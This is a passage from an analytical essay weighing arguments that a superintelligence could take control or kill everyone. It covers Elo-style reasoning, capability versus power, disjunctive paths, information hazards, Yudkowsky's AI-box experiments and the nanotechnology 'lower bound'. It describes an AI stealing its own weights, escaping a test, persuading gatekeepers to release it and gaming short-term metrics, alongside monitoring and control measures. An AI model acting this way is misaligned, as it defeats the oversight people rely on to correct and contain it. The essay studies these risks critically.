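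An AI could take all of these tests in a chat window. None of them measures how well an AI could run a laboratory, keep its computers supplied with electricity, or get anything built while people tried to stop it. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was closer to a real contest because it involved a company's actual defenses, but it also took place entirely on computers.

The missing measurements make a large difference to the Elo calculation. Suppose someone thinks a superintelligence is equally likely to have no advantage or an 800-point advantage in a struggle for control. Its expected score is the average of 0.5 and 0.99, or about 0.75, rather than the 0.91 implied by the average advantage of 400 points. The less we know about the gap, the less confident the prediction should be, even if our best guess about its size stays the same. A defender of the argument can answer that a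 superintelligence is by definition far ahead of us at nearly everything. That is true of mental tasks, but much of the disagreement is about how much being better at them would help in a struggle for control.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the word "intelligence" obscures this question. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. On a chessboard the two are almost the same, because the rules let players make any legal move they think of. Elsewhere, someone who knows the best move may lack the money, equipment or permission to make it. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan describes a big gap between AI models and products, and says that evaluating a model doesn't tell us whether the products are useful.

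Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people owe their power mainly to tools, that AI is another tool, and that an AI should be compared with people who are using AI. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his technology blog, they reject the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labor superfluous, and they expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work. They list many means of control besides alignment, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and giving each system only the access it needs.

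Kraus applies the same distinction to the story of Sable. People could have strengthened each barrier that Sable gets past. If the company had tighter security, Sable might not be able to steal a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up a model. Cheap, fast language models could also check everything a more advanced AI writes for signs of a plot.

Those who find the chess argument convincing reply that capability tends to turn into power. Hinton illustrates this with a story on the podcast The Diary of a CEO (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). A company has a very dumb chief executive and a very smart assistant. He feels in charge because she makes his suggestions work. This arrangement can carry on happily, but in the bad version of the story she starts to wonder why they need him.

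The journalist Timothy B. Lee offers a historical counterexample in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He notes that the physicists who built the atomic bomb and the mathematicians who broke Nazi codes didn't end up running their countries. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman were less brilliant than Enrico Fermi or Alan Turing but had no trouble staying in control, because the work required resources that only governments could mobilize.

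Lee's example shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. It shows much less about what happens when the smarter party wants power, since Fermi and Turing were on their leaders' side and never tried to overthrow them. Hinton's assistant does want power, and unlike Fermi, she works for people who already depend on her for everything. Whether AI ends up in a similar position depends partly on how much work people hand over to it, and years of helpful AI would give them good reason to hand over more. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction shows that the chess argument skips a step, but it doesn't show that people will keep the power they have now.

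### Systems too complex to predict

Lee's main objection builds on Yudkowsky and Soares's own explanation of why nobody can design an AI's goals in advance. They say of evolution that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Lee agrees, and thinks the same is true of living organisms, wars and elections. If so, a superintelligence couldn't design new life forms or win a war by reasoning alone. It would have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. Chess programs, by contrast, can look many moves ahead because the rules are simple and both players see the whole board.

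One reply is that a superintelligence could win without predicting events, as long as it responded to surprises faster and better than its opponents did. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, by reacting to the room's temperature. Generals can't predict battles either, but some of them win far more often than others.

Whether greater skill is enough for a superintelligence to win depends on how many attempts it gets. In a game with so much luck that the better player wins only 55% of single rounds, that player finishes ahead in a match of 101 rounds about 84% of the time. A superintelligence that could fail repeatedly without anyone noticing would be playing the long match, but it would get only one round if people would shut it down after its first failed attempt. Chess involves very little luck, so it makes a single attempt look much safer for the stronger player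 than it may be.

Another reply is that experiments are necessary but would not take long. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would get far more out of existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would make the most ambitious inventions easy, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. Lee's objection therefore doesn't settle the outcome, but it does imply that people would have more time to notice and react.

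Lee also points out that a person can avoid a crushing loss to Stockfish by playing the moves that a second copy of Stockfish recommends. He expects rival companies to release AIs of similar ability within months of each other, so a rogue AI would have to outsmart people who were taking advice from the second-best AI. The Elo gap between the two sides might then be quite small.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we wouldn't know how to make the other AIs take our side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave us out. Barak and Edelman mention that in chess, teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but that programs have since become so strong that the human presumably adds nothing. A person who copies Stockfish's moves has a good chance of winning, but only because Stockfish reliably tries to win for them. Lee's defense needs AI advisers that are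 trustworthy and nearly as capable as the rogue AI, so it depends on solving at least part of the alignment problem.

### Long-range planning

Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that AI will far surpass people in many fields, but they doubt that this will help much with plans that take years and involve huge numbers of people. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a simple rule of thumb, but its advantage shrinks for later dates, until neither does better than the seasonal average. They think politics and business are similar, so an AI chief executive might be only slightly better than a human one, even though an AI engineer would be far better than a human engineer.

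Barak and Edelman use test scores from the Swedish army to argue that quick and accurate thinking is not the key to leadership. If it were, they say, the people at the top would come from the best 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. Chief executives of large Swedish companies scored only about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2, but the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman conclude that the real contest would be between AIs with long-term goals and people assisted by AIs that only do short-term work, and that the people might well be able to compete.

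The Swedish figures are weak evidence. They compare people only with other people, whose abilities fall within a fairly narrow range, and boards choose executives for many reasons besides test scores. The weather comparison is better, but it doesn't hold for things that accumulate. Next year's weather depends very little on today's, whereas an organization that gains a little money and technology each month will have more of both next year, even if it never plans more than a month ahead. An AI with a large short-term advantage might therefore not need a brilliant long-term plan.

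Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. That standard is too strict, because they claimed only that such an advantage is unlikely. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, where the essay was also posted, argued that if an AI learns to cheat on short-term measures of its work, its owners will start judging it by longer-term results, which may train it to pursue longer-term goals.

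The forecasting contests offer a rough test of Barak and Edelman's idea that prediction has a ceiling and that good human forecasters are already near it. The idea is probably right if AI stays level with the best human forecasters for several years while it keeps improving at mathematics. If AI clearly outperforms them, the ceiling is higher than Barak and Edelman thought.

### Many paths at once

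Hinton gave a second reason not to name a path in the same podcast interview. When the host, Steven Bartlett, asked whether an AI might turn people against each other, Hinton replied that "there's so many ways in which the superintelligence could get rid of us" and that it was "not worth speculating about", although he had just speculated that it would probably choose something biological. He said people should instead find out how to stop an AI from ever wanting to get rid of us. A few weeks earlier, he had told RNZ that an AI could take over in many ways and that he didn't "even want to speculate" about which.

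This is a *disjunctive argument*, which holds that an outcome is likely because many separate paths lead to it, even if each is unlikely. Suppose there are ten paths, each with a 5% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one works. A skeptic could therefore find every path implausible and still have to take the overall risk seriously.

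The total falls if the paths tend to succeed or fail together. For instance, they might all depend on whether intelligence can overcome a lack of physical resources. In each row of this table, every path still has a 5% chance of working, considered alone.

| How the ten paths are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 40% |
| 50% chance that the world allows takeovers; each path then has a 10% chance | 33% |
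| 10% chance that the world allows takeovers; each path then has a 50% chance | 10% |
| All work or none do | 5% |

The same kind of correlation weakened the skeptics' argument that an AI would have to get past many checkpoints. Neither side can assume the items on its list are independent without good reason. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about power, most of the paths fail for the same reason, so listing more of them hardly changes the total probability.

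The AI reaches even 40% only if it can tell which path would work or can keep trying until it finds one. An AI that chose blindly and had only one attempt would succeed 5% of the time, no matter how many paths there were. A superintelligence would presumably choose better, but how much better depends on how well it can predict complex systems, which brings us back to Lee's objection.

The disjunctive argument is therefore a poor reason for not listing any paths. Without a list, a listener can't tell whether "so many ways" means ten different paths or one path described ten times, and can't judge whether 5% is a fair guess for each. If each of ten independent paths had a 0.5% chance instead, the combined chance would be about 5% rather than 40%.

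A list would also help defenders. If the ten paths are independent, blocking one lowers the total only from 40% to 37%, which supports Hinton's view that guarding against particular methods won't save us. But if the list shows that eight of the ten require the same kind of laboratory, securing those laboratories would leave two paths and a total of about 10%.

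## Withholding details because they could be misused

If someone publishes a list of laboratories that defenders should secure, attackers can use it to choose which ones to break into. Some people who think they know a way AI could kill everyone therefore refuse to describe it. They assume that a person can work out the path in advance and that someone else might then use it, whereas the chess argument is that nobody can work it out in advance.

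### How true information causes harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) limits infohazards to true information. A scenario that could never work therefore isn't an infohazard, so anyone who withholds a scenario as an infohazard is also claiming that at least part of it would work.

Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Proof that something is possible also encourages others to attempt it.

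Drawing attention to facts can create an *attention hazard* even if they are already published. An attacker has countless ways to do harm, and anyone who points out a few especially potent ones shortens the search for the best. Bostrom noted that the better defenders focus on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. This is awkward for Dubber and Lazar, who want to know which paths are easiest, because the ranking most useful to a government would also be the most useful to an attacker.

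He also described a *signaling hazard*, in which raising a subject affects how listeners see the speaker. Serious people can lose their reputations by working on topics that attract crackpots, and someone who says "I know how the world could end but can't tell you" might sound like a crackpot.

Bostrom catalogued harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so his paper doesn't show that silence is usually right. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an enemy who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

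### Who gives this reason

One commenter in an online forum discussion of how AI might kill everyone had "a few very specific world-ending scenarios" but hesitated to share them for fear of making them more likely. The commenter also thought the lack of detailed scenarios was holding back efforts to get people to worry about AI, and asked at what point sharing them would be worth the risk.

Someone in the discussion replied to the commenter in favor of publishing, arguing that whoever controls the first superintelligence will already know the realistic scenarios and that about 99.9999999% of other readers could never carry one out. The figure surely wasn't meant literally, but in a world of eight billion it would leave about eight people who might be able to, and one would be enough if the method were sufficiently easy. The better point in the reply was that the commenter was probably not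 the first to think of these scenarios.

When effective altruists told Thorstad that details were an information hazard, they were talking about pandemics, where the worry about misuse is easiest to understand.

Prominent authors on AI risk rarely say they are withholding details to prevent misuse. Yudkowsky relied on the chess argument at TED, Hinton said there were too many paths to speculate about, and Coxon named some broad dangers in an interview. Yudkowsky and Soares published the story of Sable, and The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (2025) quotes their best guess that a real AI would use "weird technology we didn't even think was possible". They were appealing to the limits of human foresight, not to secrecy, so objections to secrecy don't apply to most of the famous warnings. A defender also can't excuse a vague warning as responsible caution if the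 speaker never gave that reason.

### The case for silence

The case for withholding details is strongest when it starts with human misuse. Many imagined ways for AI to kill everyone include a step that a small group of people might also manage without waiting for a superintelligence, perhaps with help from an existing AI. An author who withholds the details can still publish them later, but can't take them back once they are published.

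Even a small risk of misuse can outweigh what one more scenario adds to the debate. If publishing a scenario added a one in 100,000 chance of an attack that killed ten million people, it would cause an expected 100 deaths. But if it also lowered the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, it would save an expected 800 lives. Nobody can measure either probability, so careful people could disagree about whether to publish. Publication is irreversible, which is a reason to wait when unsure.

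This argument for withholding details applies only to the stages that people could carry out, because a human attacker couldn't use a path that depends on inventions beyond any human. An author could also explain in general terms how an AI might earn money, acquire computers or recruit helpers without giving dangerous details, and could name only the broad kind of weapon, as newspapers already do. Fear of misuse therefore justifies leaving out part of the path, but seldom all of it.

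### Withheld or missing?

The main objection is that outsiders can't tell a withheld argument from a missing one. Someone with a dangerous scenario and someone with no scenario can both say "I'd rather not explain", and neither loses anything by saying it. How far a listener should lower their estimate of the risk depends on how often people with good arguments stay silent. Psychologists have run experiments on whether listeners actually distrust secret information.

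Secrecy also hides honest mistakes. The forum commenter may sincerely believe that the scenarios would work. A biologist or a power engineer might find a fatal flaw within minutes of reading them, but while the scenarios stay secret, no expert can correct the commenter.

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments are the best-known case of secrecy about AI risk. One proposal for handling a dangerous AI was to seal it in a computer and let it communicate only by text with a human gatekeeper. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would talk its way out, and he tested this by playing the AI himself in an online chat.

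Yudkowsky announced the first two AI-box experiments to a mailing list (*AI-Box Experiments*, 2002). He played an AI trying to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out of a box, first with Nathan Russell and then with David McFadzean. He would have owed Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had kept him in, and the only rules agreed in advance were secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Both men let him out. His later protocol bars the AI player from offering real payments and forbids both players to reveal anything except the result, unless both consent.

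Yudkowsky refused to let people read the conversations, mainly because he didn't want readers to dismiss the result in hindsight by saying that they wouldn't have been convinced. He also appealed half-jokingly to misuse, saying that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", as if the human mind had a master password.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, told Yudkowsky he would never have believed that committed people could change their minds in two hours. Yudkowsky replied that the session with McFadzean had lasted around four. Finney also seems to have seen that outsiders had little evidence to go on. He proposed that third parties question future gatekeepers in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how firmly they meant to keep the AI in. This would have made the result more convincing without revealing any of the conversation.

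Michael Wiik called the idea "ridiculous" and wasn't sure what such experiments would prove. He asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper decides what breaks the rules and must personally send the email announcing the AI's release. A later forum commenter complained that nobody can tell whether it was a good experiment without the transcripts. Another thought that a human player's success under such handicaps was at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could do the same.

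If the gatekeepers were honest, the results refute the claim that nobody could be talked into opening the box. But we can't tell from the results why these two opened it. Their decisions are evidence about the danger if they were frightened or outargued, but not if they decided that a win for Yudkowsky would be good publicity for AI safety. The stakes were also tiny, and we can't infer from two mailing-list volunteers how often the tactic would work on a trained guard. The story has since been exaggerated. The Spectator presented it as part of the case against superintelligence and wrote that the AI "had only two hours" to win its freedom, when two hours was actually the minimum.

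### Kaminsky's internet flaw

Security researchers have long had to persuade people of dangers that the researchers don't want to describe. *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (MIT Technology Review, 2008) reports that in early 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to fake websites. Kaminsky privately told the makers of the affected software, and they released fixes together on July 8.

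He announced the flaw that day but planned to withhold the details for 30 days, according to CircleID's *Day 30*. He wanted publicity to push companies to update their software while "keeping the bad guys in the dark".

Some experts suspected Kaminsky of repackaging old work. David Dagon, a Georgia Tech researcher whom Kaminsky's side had briefed, replied that suppliers around the world would hardly have released patches at the same time for no reason. The loudest critic was Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano, but he publicly retracted his criticism by the end of the day. Matasano came to learn the actual details of the flaw.

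Ptacek (2008) still disliked the secrecy. In a message to a security mailing list, he objected to Kaminsky's "appeal to gag other researchers who find the problem independently". He also pointed out that Kaminsky was getting a huge wave of press just before a conference talk on the subject. A secret can benefit the person who keeps it, which is one reason to want someone else to check it.

The secret lasted 13 days. eWeek reported that on July 21 an outsider, Halvar Flake, guessed the flaw on a blog, and Matasano posted a confirmation. The firm took its post down and Ptacek apologized, but copies could still be found through Google. Kaminsky (2008) later noted in *Black Ops 2008* that the first person to find the flaw had needed only about two days. He still thought the delay had protected hundreds of millions of users. MIT Technology Review reported that when he gave the full details in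 August, the flaw was worse than he had first revealed, because attackers could also use it to get into email accounts and interfere with online transactions.

Kaminsky won people over because experts he briefed could test whether the attack worked, and because he had set a date for telling everyone else. He had to keep the details secret for only a few weeks because a fix already existed. Someone who withholds a path to an AI catastrophe has no fix to wait for, so there is no obvious date for disclosing it.

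### The cryptography warnings of 2026

In late 2026, AI companies faced the same problem on a larger scale. On November 16, Anthropic privately gave several cryptographers mathematical results its AI had found. The results concerned lattice problems, which underlie several standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption designed to resist future quantum computers.

Bostrom's warning about clumsy secrecy evidently applies to careful secrecy too. Rumors spread before anyone published, partly from the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, which listed 21 respected cryptographers and a "forthcoming statement". Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, found it ironic that a group formed to give calm advice had fed the speculation, because people took the experts' coordination as a sign of catastrophe.

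The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a warning without details when he told blog readers that the labs almost certainly had breakthroughs they hadn't published. Hundreds of people on social media called him things like an irresponsible rumor-monger, and one demanded that his university fire him. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), he compared the situation to a bag that meows. He had been almost certain there was a cat inside, and he had also heard rumors of venomous snakes that he could neither confirm nor dismiss.

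Anthropic published its findings on November 30, and they did include a new attack. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack would take vastly more computation than known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Once the details were public, experts could explain within hours how worried people should be.

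Two days later, the US National Security Agency urged an immediate switch to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice results. This time, the companies are withholding their methods and even the exact dates of discovery.

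Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described a week of mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat. Bitcoin plunged and security companies' shares soared. A US official reassured people that "bank accounts are not being drained" and that they didn't need to hoard food. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The NSA had briefed the centre, so this confirmation was not wholly independent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, concluded that the rumors had been partly right but that, as far as anyone could tell, AI had not "cracked" encryption.

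Outsiders have good reason to believe the companies without seeing the mathematics, because two rivals reported similar findings and officials in two countries vouched for them. The companies are also acting on the warning at their own expense, by moving their systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They also told everyone else what to do, and a bank can replace its encryption without knowing how the attack works. But the secrecy left people unable to judge how serious the danger was, which is also the usual complaint about vague warnings of extinction.

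### Ways to check a secret claim

The simplest way to make a secret claim believable is to brief someone privately. This works best if that person is a known doubter with a reputation to lose, as Ptacek was, and if the claim is easy to test. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, contrasts two attacks that Anthropic's AI had found by July. One broke a weakened version of a scheme called HAWK in a few hours, so anyone with the code could see it work. The other only sped up an attack on AES, a widely used cipher. A computer-checked proof helps in such a case, but experts still have to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

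A panel of independent reviewers extends the briefing to a larger audience. The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its verdict even though the verdict made Anthropic's result look less alarming, which gives outsiders a reason to trust the group's next verdict. The group also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them, since reviewers who see only the successful attacks will get a distorted picture.

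A *cryptographic commitment* lets an author prove later what they knew earlier. The author runs a document through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes only the fingerprint. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. When the author releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that it hasn't changed.

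In November, Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, tweeted the fingerprint of the unpublished paper's title. Aaronson reports that an outsider, Michael DeBono, then found the title by having AI models guess plausible titles until one matched the fingerprint. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long string of random characters to the title before making the fingerprint. With 128 random bits, even someone who guessed the right title would have about 3.4 × 10^38 possible strings to try.

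A commitment proves only that the author had the text, and the text may be wrong. An author could also commit to twenty conflicting forecasts and later reveal the one that came true, so readers need to know how many commitments the author made.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a claim is true without revealing why. Google used one in March 2026, after its researcher Craig Gidney found a way to make quantum attacks on a common type of encryption ten times more efficient. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that outsiders could verify the result without learning sensitive details of the attack. Within weeks, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) announced a forged proof of an even better result. The security firm had exploited bugs in Google's code, without making any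 quantum discovery. Google then fixed the bugs, and its original scientific claim was unaffected.

The secret lasted about two months. A French researcher, André Schrottenloher, read the team's earlier papers and worked out similarly efficient circuits. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) congratulated him, gave up on this way of withholding details, and advised, "We should just publish openly." Gidney wrote that announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, that knowing a solution exists can make it easier to find, and that the announcement helps criminals work out whom to threaten.

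### Could any of this work for a prediction about AI?

A zero-knowledge proof could not show that AI could kill everyone while keeping the method secret. It needs a claim that a computer can check, such as whether a circuit gives the right answer, and no program can check whether a superintelligence would succeed.

Commitments could work for the early stages of a path. In 2024, someone could have written a scenario in which AI agents escape a test and hack another company, and published only its fingerprint. Releasing the text after the attack on Hugging Face would have earned them some credit for foresight. But describing early stages in general terms is seldom dangerous, so an ordinary public forecast would have worked just as well. A commitment is useless for the final stage, because if the prediction comes true, nobody will be left to check the fingerprint.

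Private review is more promising. The main objection is that there may be no withheld scenario, and a panel could settle that by reading it. Biologists and engineers could then check the steps that depend on existing knowledge, and report that the path would work for an AI with certain abilities or that it fails at some point. They couldn't test whether an AI will have those abilities or want to use them, so two honest reviewers might still disagree in a way that experts testing Kaminsky's attack would not. Skeptics should choose some of the reviewers, and the panel should promise in advance to publish its verdict either way. Gidney's experience suggests that confirming that an easy method of mass killing exists would encourage people to look for it. The panel could reduce that risk by naming no method and giving its verdict only on the path as a whole.

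Researchers can also turn part of a prediction into a demonstration. In 2002 Yudkowsky had to play the AI himself. A team today could use a real model in that role and run the test hundreds of times. It could let skeptics pick the gatekeepers and question them in public first, as Finney suggested. The team could then publish how often the gatekeepers gave in and keep the most effective messages private.

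## Nanotechnology and other examples offered as a minimum

Some people who warn about AI do describe how it could kill everyone, but only as a minimum that a superintelligence would improve on. Yudkowsky's usual example is nanotechnology, meaning machines on the scale of molecules.

### How a minimum is supposed to work

In mathematics, a lower bound is a value that an unknown quantity can't fall below. If an athlete has cleared two meters in the high jump, the best possible human jump must be at least two meters. We can know this without knowing who will make the best jump or what technique they will use.

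The argument about AI has the same form:

1. People have thought of a method of killing everyone that is physically possible.
2. A superintelligence could think of it too, and could carry it out.
3. It would pass over this method only for one that worked better.
4. A hostile superintelligence would therefore be at least as dangerous as the example.

The conclusion follows easily if the method really is available to the AI, because the AI's best option is at least as good as any other option it has. It is harder to show that the method is available. We know that people can jump two meters because judges have measured it, but nobody has tested a way to cause human extinction.

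Doubt about the example lowers the minimum. Suppose someone is 30% confident that an AI could build a certain technology, and thinks the technology would then have a 90% chance of killing everyone. The example supports a minimum risk of 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. Other methods might raise the total, but we can't tell from this example by how much.

A useful example also has to be something an AI could do from its starting position, with equipment it could get, before people stopped it. Physical possibility isn't enough. Physics allows a city on Mars, but no company could build one next year without anybody noticing.

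A speaker can offer such an example and still believe, as Yudkowsky does, that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would actually do.

### Yudkowsky's example

In June 2022, Yudkowsky posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to kill everyone. In the second, he claimed that a sufficiently powerful AI would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". In his "lower-bound model" of how this would happen, the AI develops self-copying nanotechnology and uses it to kill everyone. He thought losing a conflict with such an AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second.

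Yudkowsky said he used nanotechnology because people had already analyzed in some detail what "definitely look like physically attainable lower bounds" on what it could do. The idea goes back to Eric Drexler, an engineer who proposed tiny factories that would assemble materials molecule by molecule. An older version of Yudkowsky's example appears in the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 investigation by the blogger titotal. In that version, Yudkowsky wrote that from a human perspective "any technology more advanced than molecular nanotech is just overkill".

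In this example, the AI uses nanotechnology both to kill people and to do the work they were doing. Richards and his co-authors thought a superintelligence would need people to supply energy and computer chips, but an AI with factories that copy themselves would not.

Yudkowsky wrote that when he first used the example, critics asked how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding (predicting the shape that a protein folds into) without planet-sized computers. He remarked that "one hears less of this after the advent of AlphaFold 2", a Google DeepMind system that predicts those shapes with high accuracy on ordinary hardware. He was right about that objection, and its failure is a good reason to distrust claims that a problem is too hard for any possible mind. But AlphaFold 2 removed only one obstacle. It also learned from a huge collection of protein structures that scientists had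 spent decades measuring, so it doesn't show that an AI could do without experiments in a field where nobody has collected such data.

Nanotechnology comes up in several other items on the list. Yudkowsky treats the ability to build it as one sign that an AI has become dangerous. He also uses it to argue that developers can't train an AI for the most important tasks by letting it fail a million times, because each failure would do too much harm. He mentions dangerous abilities that don't involve nanotechnology, such as hacking enough computers to build a smarter AI, or manipulating people as if they were machinery. So his case doesn't depend entirely on nanotechnology, though neither ability is a full path to everyone's death.

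### Could anyone build it?

By 2021, Yudkowsky was calling the machines in his example "diamondoid bacteria". The computational physicist titotal, who works on nanoscale simulations, found no scientific paper that used the phrase and traced its first appearance online to a tweet Yudkowsky posted that September. titotal warned that people who looked it up and found nothing would assume Yudkowsky was making things up. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism, had already cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss AI risk and called it "patently ridiculous".

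In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build Drexler's kind of factory in four stages. It hoped to finish three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. According to titotal, everything on the group's list of publications was theory or computer simulation. The only experimental team to join, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months because it was so hard to work with. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without completing its first stage. titotal guessed that at the current rate of research the technology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

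A second critique, *Grey goo is unlikely*, examines the features that would supposedly make such machines superior to living cells. ("Grey goo" is the nickname for a disaster in which self-copying machines consume the Earth.) One problem is that most 3D printers melt their material, but a microscopic machine couldn't keep one part much hotter than the rest. A defender of Drexler might object that the paper refutes only a bad design, a complaint people have also made about the chemist Richard Smalley, an earlier opponent of Drexler's. That would be a fair objection to someone who claimed that no design could ever work, but here it is the person offering nanotechnology as a minimum who needs a design that works.

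titotal was more tentative about the harder question of what a superintelligence could do. titotal considered only the next decade or so and assumed that AI would not rapidly improve itself, which leaves out the situation Yudkowsky fears. Within those limits, titotal expected slow physical work to hold an AI back. A program can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but an accurate simulation of molecules can take weeks even on a supercomputer, and someone still has to order parts, prepare samples and maintain the equipment. titotal thought people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an AI that tried to develop nanotechnology, provided they looked for it.

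One reader replied that weeks or even months of simulation wouldn't matter to a patient AI that nobody had noticed. That is a good answer to the objection about delay, but it doesn't address the need for a laboratory. AI can do far more of the theory now than it could in 2023, when titotal used it mostly for help with code and paperwork. But experiments don't speed up in proportion to theory, and a project that needs years of experiments is hard to hide.

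titotal didn't show that the technology is impossible and didn't claim to. The investigation showed that nobody knows whether it can be built, which falls well short of Yudkowsky's "definitely". For many purposes the difference would hardly matter, since people reasonably worry about technologies that might be possible. It matters a great deal for a lower bound, because we can't say that an AI could do *at least* this much if we don't know whether it could do this much.

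### Is the example beside the point?

Some readers thought titotal had missed the point. One complained that the post was presented as a response to concerns about AI but almost entirely ignored those concerns, and looked instead at what human researchers could achieve soon. titotal replied that the post investigated only one method and never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole. Another reader asked what could count as evidence against a superintelligence doing something, other than the physical difficulty of doing it.

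The commenters then argued about a story one of them told about a ship. Alice has said ten times that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert, shows that the boilers are fine, and Alice says that the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter who told the story said that Alice could still be right, but that people should notice that she changed her reason and believe her a little less.

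Someone objected that the original theory was sabotage, and that exploding boilers were only one answer to people who kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. In a longer version of the objection, the saboteur was MacGyver, the television hero who improvises his way out of everything, and the commenter said that learning the boilers were safe didn't measurably change the chance that he would sink the ship. The first commenter reasonably replied that if Alice's side picked the ten clearest ways for MacGyver to sink the ship, and none of them turned out to work, we should surely be less worried, so the failure of one should make us at least slightly less worried.

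As an illustration, suppose we consider two views equally likely. On the first, an AI would have many ways to kill everyone, so any example that a thoughtful person picks has a 60% chance of being sound. On the second, workable methods are rare and the chance is only 30%. If one example fails, our confidence in the first view should fall from 50% to about 36%. If ten independent examples fail, it should fall below 1%. Someone who thinks an example is equally likely to fail on either view won't change their mind when it does, but they also couldn't have counted the example as evidence for the first view.

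A speaker can fairly reply that the example is beside the point if they have good independent reasons to expect the same outcome. If a chess teacher makes a mistake while demonstrating a forced win, we still expect Stockfish to beat a beginner, because it has beaten so many strong players. No AI has a comparable record against humanity, so the argument depends more on the example of what an AI could do than it would in chess, and is weakened more if the example fails.

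The reply is also fair if the speaker has another example that is at least as well supported. One commenter told titotal that diamond machines are unnecessary because engineered microbes could kill everyone. Microbes may be a better example, since they exist. But in Yudkowsky's list, nanotechnology also lets the AI do without people. An AI that killed everyone with a disease would still need somebody to run the power stations, so the objection that it depends on us would apply again.

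Another reader took "diamondoid bacteria" as shorthand for anything that combines the strengths of living things with those of human engineering. This reading makes the claim much harder to refute, but it also makes the phrase less useful as an example, because covering any advanced technology that might exist between biology and machinery doesn't show that a particular one exists.

The reply is unfair when the speaker was relying on the example. Yudkowsky wrote that the analyses of nanotechnology were "sufficient to carry the point" that an AI could gain overwhelming power without human infrastructure. If an AI couldn't build nanotechnology, or couldn't build it in time, this claim needs a different example. Without one, it rests on the general expectation that the smarter side wins.

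A doubtful example can also make people trust the speaker less, especially if they know the science. In 2013, the LessWrong post *For FAI* ("FAI" stands for friendly AI, an old term for aligned AI) asked whether nanotechnology was the best way to introduce the problem. Its writer worried that the example might put off physicists and other people who get uncomfortable when an explanation starts to invoke magic, since the field wanted to attract them.

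A later forum argument shows how this can happen. A critic who simulates crystals for a living said that a defender of the example was making false claims about biology so that the machines would sound more impressive. The defender answered that a more accurate comparison would add nothing to the explanation of how people would die. That is a reasonable view of a teaching aid, but the defender gained very little by simplifying, because the critic then gave an accurate version in two sentences.

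### The forecast from 1999

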